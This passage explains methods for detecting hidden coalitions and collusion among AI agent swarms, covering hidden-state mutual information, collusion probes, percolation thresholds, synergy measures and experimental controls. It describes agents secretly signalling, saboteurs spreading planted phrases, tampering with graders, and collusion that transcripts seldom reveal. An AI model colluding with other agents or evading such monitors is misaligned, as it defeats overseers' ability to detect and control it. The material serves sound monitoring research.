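Questioning agents shows whether a population has drifted, but not which agents form groups. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) look for groups using the agents' hidden states, the numbers inside a neural network as it processes an input. They define a coalition as a set of agents whose hidden states depend more on one another than on those of agents outside the set.

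Their measure of dependence is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

H is the entropy used earlier for targets, and H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two variables taken together. Suppose an observer records one internal feature of agents A and B at 100 moments, and the feature is either on or off:

| | B on | B off |
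|---|---|---|
| A on | 40 | 10 |
| A off | 10 | 40 |

Each agent's feature is on half the time, so H(X) and H(Y) are 1 bit each. The joint entropy of the four combinations is 1.72 bits, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1.72 = 0.28 bits. The mutual information would be 0 if all four cells held 25, and 1 bit if the features always matched.

Mutual information measures dependence but does not identify its cause, because the table looks the same whether A is messaging B or both are reacting to the same news.

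### Splitting the graph by its spectrum

Berg and colleagues calculate the mutual information for every pair of agents and treat it as the strength of a link. They then look for the weakest place to cut the graph in two. Trying every possible cut would take too long, so they use the graph's spectrum, a set of numbers called eigenvalues that describe its structure. If M is the table of link strengths and D is a table with each agent's total link strength on its diagonal, they calculate

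L = I − D^(−1/2) M D^(−1/2)

where I is now the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each eigenvalue of L comes with a list of numbers, one for each agent. In the list for the second-smallest eigenvalue, agents with positive numbers go on one side of the cut and agents with negative numbers on the other.

Suppose A and B share 0.3 bits, C and D share 0.3 bits, and every other pair shares 0.1. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.8, 1.6 and 1.6. The eigenvector for 0.8 is proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1), and its signs separate A and B from C and D. Applying the method again within each group can reveal smaller groups.

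The method produces a cut even when there are no coalitions, so Berg and colleagues also calculate R, the average mutual information within the two sides divided by the average between them. A value close to 1 means the cut is not meaningful. In the example, R is 3.

### What the two validations tested

Berg and colleagues first validated the method on 12 small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. They divided the networks into three groups of four, each made up of two pairs, and rewarded agents for choosing the same action as their partners. In four of five runs the first cut separated one group cleanly from the other two, and further cuts recovered all six pairs in every run. When two agents swapped groups midway through training, rewards dipped only briefly, but the mutual information changed to show the new groups in all five runs.

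Berg and colleagues also trained 12 agents separately, each to follow one of three fixed rules. Agents with the same rule agreed 98.4% of the time, although they had never interacted. Two methods that clustered agents by behaviour falsely detected three coalitions. The hidden states gave an R of 1.01, correctly indicating no coalition.

That success depended on giving each agent its own random input during the measurement. When all the agents received the same inputs, the three false groups reappeared in the hidden states, so examining the hidden states was not enough to avoid the false alarm.

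This also weakens the first validation. In that test, members of a group received the same target in each episode, and each pair shared a second target. The agents exchanged no messages, and the rest of their input never changed. The shared targets therefore seem to have been the only possible source of dependence between their hidden states. The test shows that the method can find agents with common inputs, but not that the method can distinguish common inputs from contact. Berg and colleagues accept that mutual information alone cannot make that distinction.

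The second validation used one small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, and no interacting agents. The model read 200 versions of a text about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and the researchers treated its hidden states at the four names as four agents. When the text described two teams, the method recovered them in all five runs. When the text described a single team, the method's cut matched the two-team split in one of five runs, about what would be expected by chance.

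The ratios were small, at 1.09 for two teams and 1.00 for one, which may be partly due to estimation error. With 200 samples sorted into eight ranges for each variable, even two unrelated variables appear to share about 0.18 bits on average. This error raises every pair's value and pushes R towards 1.

In another test, the text named A and B as a team but described A working closely with C. The method grouped the agents by team name in all five runs, and detected A's work with C only when the names were removed. If this also happens in real swarms, an agent's official team assignment could hide the unofficial cooperation that an operator wants to find.

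The method requires every agent's hidden states, so a company can use it only on models whose internals it can access. OpenAI could in principle have recorded these states in July, but Hugging Face could not have. The method also needs many measurements at matching times for each pair of agents, and about 1,200 agents form roughly 719,400 pairs.

### Probes trained on collusion

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's hidden states to recognise something specific, such as lying. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) use probes to give each agent a suspicion score, then combine the scores into a statistic for the group. They trained the probes on committee discussions and tested them on blackjack games in which agents secretly signalled the card count. On each of four models, the best way of combining the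 scores ranked a colluding game above an honest one at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and examples of collusion, caught 11 of 20 colluding games.

No single way of combining the scores was best in every test. This fits the theory, in which the best statistic depends on how many agents are colluding and how strong each one's signal is, neither of which an operator knows in advance.

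In those experiments, the researchers had instructed the agents to collude. When Rose and colleagues tried the probes on agents that colluded without instructions, the results transferred only partly. Such collusion can be hard to detect by reading transcripts, since in one environment only 2 of 229 colluding episodes mentioned the coordination.

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) points out that in earlier tests every colluding agent had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. The paper adds agents that are told to collude but refuse. It also gives agents identical prompts and lets each decide whether to join. Probes could still pick out colluders, even from messages written before the agents had said anything suspicious in public. This is encouraging, but emergent behaviour may involve no invitation to collude.

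### Collusion as a sharp transition

In *Critical Mass*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Jenkins derives thresholds at which a population becomes able to sustain collusion. Beyond certain values of agent count, network density and communication bandwidth, "coordinated malicious activity" keeps itself going. Jenkins compares this with percolation, in which one large connected cluster suddenly appears as links are added to a random graph.

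In such a graph, the transition comes when agents average one link each. With 1,000 agents and an average of half a link each, all the clusters are small. With 1.5 links each, about 58% of the agents belong to one cluster, and with two links each, about 80% do. The transition occurs at a density of about 0.1% for 1,000 agents but only 0.01% for 10,000. A density below the threshold in a small test could therefore be well above it in a large swarm.

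Jenkins also borrows the basic reproduction number from epidemiology, defined here as the average number of agents that one compromised agent compromises. If each compromised agent contacts ten others and corrupts 8% of them, the reproduction number is 0.8, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches five on average before dying out. At 12%, the reproduction number is 1.2, and a large outbreak would reach about 31% of the population.

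Jenkins derived the thresholds and the conditions for system-wide failure mathematically, then checked them in simulations rather than on a deployed swarm. The abstract gives no numerical threshold and no rule for deciding which coordinated activity counts as malicious, and an operator would need both to build an alarm from the theory.

Other simulations give mixed support for a sharp transition. *Indirect tipping* (2026) measures the minimum share of committed agents needed to make a population of AI agents abandon an established convention. As the population grows, that share approaches the value predicted by a simple mathematical model, and the outcome becomes less random. In Helm and colleagues' simulations, the spread increased more gradually with the number of links. With ten saboteurs among 10,000 agents, the share of honest agents storing the planted phrase rose from 10% to 26%, 58%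 and 70% as the average number of links per agent rose from 9 to 99, 999 and 9,999. All the networks were far above the percolation threshold, so being connected was evidently not enough for the phrase to reach everyone.

A shared message board also fits the network model poorly. Every agent on OpenAI's July board could read every message, so the network did not have to grow denser link by link. The agents' willingness to join probably mattered more than the number of links.

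Agents' willingness to join a scheme can also produce sharp transitions, which are hard to predict from the average. Suppose each of ten agents has a threshold, the number of others that must join before it does, and the thresholds run from 0 to 9. The first agent joins, then the second, and eventually all ten. Raising the second agent's threshold from 1 to 2 changes the average only from 4.5 to 4.6, but now no agent joins after the first.

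### Synergy without contact

Jenkins proposes to separate harmless coordination from collusion by extending partial information decomposition, a technique that divides what several agents reveal about an outcome into parts. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes these parts as unique information, which only one agent provides; redundant information, which several agents each provide; and synergistic information, which is available only from the agents together.

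Suppose two agents each pick red or blue independently at random, and a light comes on if they match. One agent's choice reveals nothing about the light, but both choices together determine whether it is on, so the pair provides 1 bit of synergistic information. If the agents instead always made the same choice, and the light showed that colour, either agent's choice would reveal the light's colour and the information would be redundant.

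Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, measured synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. Each agent names a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and do not know the size of their group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Identical agents do badly at this. If the target is 204 and all ten agents guess 20, their total of 200 is too low, but if they all then guess 21, the total rises to 210, which is too high. The group can hit the target only if its members guess differently, for example if six guess 20 and four guess 21.

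One of Riedl's tests compares how well the group's current state predicts its next state with how well the individual agents predict it:

S = I(V_t; V_(t+1)) − Σ I(X_(k,t); V_(t+1))

V_t is the group's error in round t, X_(k,t) is agent k's guess adjusted for the target, and the sum is over all agents. A positive S means the group's state contains information beyond what its members provide separately.

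Riedl ran 600 groups, split equally among three conditions: plain instructions, a different persona for each agent, and personas plus a prompt to think about what the other agents might do. S averaged above zero in all three conditions, but only about 3.5% of groups passed the test individually at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance. Pooling the groups gave a highly significant result, but an operator usually has only one swarm to judge.

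A second test, for synergy in pairs of agents, was positive in 32% of groups, but its results depended heavily on the baseline. When Riedl sorted guesses into three ranges instead of two and removed steady trends, the plain and persona groups passed but the groups told to think about others did not. When Riedl instead compared the groups with simple programs that search for the target without coordinating, the result reversed.

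The agents in the experiment had no contact with each other, but the shared feedback was enough for them to develop complementary behaviour. A monitor therefore cannot treat a positive synergy score as evidence of an unsanctioned channel.

A low score does not rule out coordination either. Suppose ten agents always move together between two equally likely targets, and the group's current target always reveals its next one. The group's state provides 1 bit about its next state, but so does each agent's state. S is therefore 1 − 10 = −9, a very low score, even though the agents all converge on the same target. Riedl and Rosas call behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information, so such convergence might not count, even if no operator had assigned it.

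Synergy also does not measure intent. Two agents that each hold half of a stolen password could have the same score as two agents that each wrote half of a program. Any method that separates collusion from useful teamwork therefore needs information about the goal as well as the amount of synergy. An operator could supply some of this information through the choice of V, for example by testing whether the agents jointly predict tampering with a grader rather than the number of tasks solved.

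According to Riedl and Rosas, a full decomposition is also intractable to compute for six or more variables, which is why Riedl worked mostly with pairs and triplets. Adding up results for small sets is manageable but can miss synergy that exists only in larger sets.

### Agreement from a common cause

Copies of one model often agree without communicating. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the agreement remains when agents cannot communicate. They ran 200 trading agents with simulated money for seven trading days in October 2026. The agents came from four model families, each divided into five groups of ten. In each family, one group was isolated and the others shared message boards or notes.

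All 50 agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, including the ten isolated agents, bought shares in the same semiconductor company, TSM. Five of the isolated agents bought at the same price in the same second. In a coordination network built from trades, those five would have looked like accounts run by one operator.

Fayaz and colleagues then measured portfolio overlap, the share of two agents' money in the same investments, leaving out a fund that the instructions offered as a neutral option. The comparison with isolated agents changes what the figures mean:

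| Model family | Isolated group | Communicating groups |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14% | 30% to 40% |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 20% to 44% on boards, 11% with shared notes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18% | 15% and 16% on collaborative boards, 31% on the competitive board |

An overlap of 16% would be twice the normal level for Grok but slightly below normal for Opus, so only the excess over the same model's isolated group is evidence of contact. Even that evidence is limited, because Fayaz and colleagues had only one group for each combination of model and communication method, and some differences could be due to chance events in a group's history.

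### Controls that separate contact from similarity

The most direct control is to run the agents in isolation. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* (2026) includes a control with no communication, and others that change only the models, the agents' behaviour or the network.

A larger excess over the isolated runs is stronger evidence. Suppose 60% of isolated agents choose a certain target and 65 of 100 agents in a live swarm choose it. If the 100 agents were independent, the share would have a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance. If only 2% of the isolated agents had chosen that target, the same 65 would be overwhelming evidence that something else was influencing the live swarm.

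Shuffling needs no extra runs of the agents if the operator shuffles recorded data, as researchers do in null models for social media accounts. Riedl swapped guesses among agents within a round to test whether it mattered which agent made which guess. Another shuffle shifted the agents' histories in time so that they no longer lined up. A time shift also removes the alignment that arises when agents react independently to the same event, so agents that all respond to one news item can still look coordinated. Riedl's simple search programs help here because they respond to the same feedback without coordinating.

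An experimenter can also shuffle who meets whom. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) randomly rematches the agents active in each round, while keeping each agent's number of meetings the same. Any difference in the outcome should then come from the choice of partners rather than the amount of contact. The paper also measures each model family's preferences before the agents have any history, and subtracts them when deciding which agents to pair.

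Staggered start times can reveal influence within a live swarm. In the trading experiment, a queue started the agents in an order that changed every morning. Some pairs started within a minute of each other, too close for either to see the other's new post. They still shared a new phrase of at least eight words in 14% of cases, because they had received the same research or used the same templates. When the later agent could see the earlier one's post, the rate of shared phrases was 6.8 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.7 to 11.8).

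The same comparison found no clear effect on that morning's trades. Pairs in communicating groups placed a matching order on 21% of mornings, compared with 11% for isolated pairs, but seeing a new post accounted for only 2.4 points, with an interval from −4.1 to 9.3. Posts may have influenced trading more slowly, since three trading rules that Fayaz and colleagues traced took one to four trading days to reach nearly all of a group. A staggered start measures only the effect of the latest message, so it misses the influence of anything agents learned earlier.

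| Control | What it rules out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated runs | Agreement from shared training, tools and inputs | Needs extra runs for each model and task |
| Separate random inputs | Agreement from a shared input | Difficult to apply to agents doing real work |
| Time shifts | Agreement that does not depend on timing | Shared events can still look like contact |
| Random rematching | Effects of the amount of contact | Does not suit a board that everyone can read |
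| Staggered starts | Agreement that exists without seeing the latest message | Misses older influence |

Choosing traces that agents rarely produce on their own can reduce the need for controls. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) studied the wording agents used on a wiki. An agent that had seen only "confirmed" on a page still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time, so capital letters are weak evidence of copying. Agents rarely produced words invented on the wiki unless they had seen them, which makes an invented label better evidence of contact than a phrase agents typically use.

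OpenAI could have built an isolated control into its July evaluations by giving perhaps 200 agents private copies of the package server, with the same software and flaws but no files from other agents. Cutting agents off from the server entirely would have been a poor comparison, because they would also have lost their tools and their route to the internet. If most agents on the shared server had turned to Hugging Face and hardly any of the 200 had, contact between agents would have been the likely cause. The comparison would not have shown whether a coordinator had directed them.
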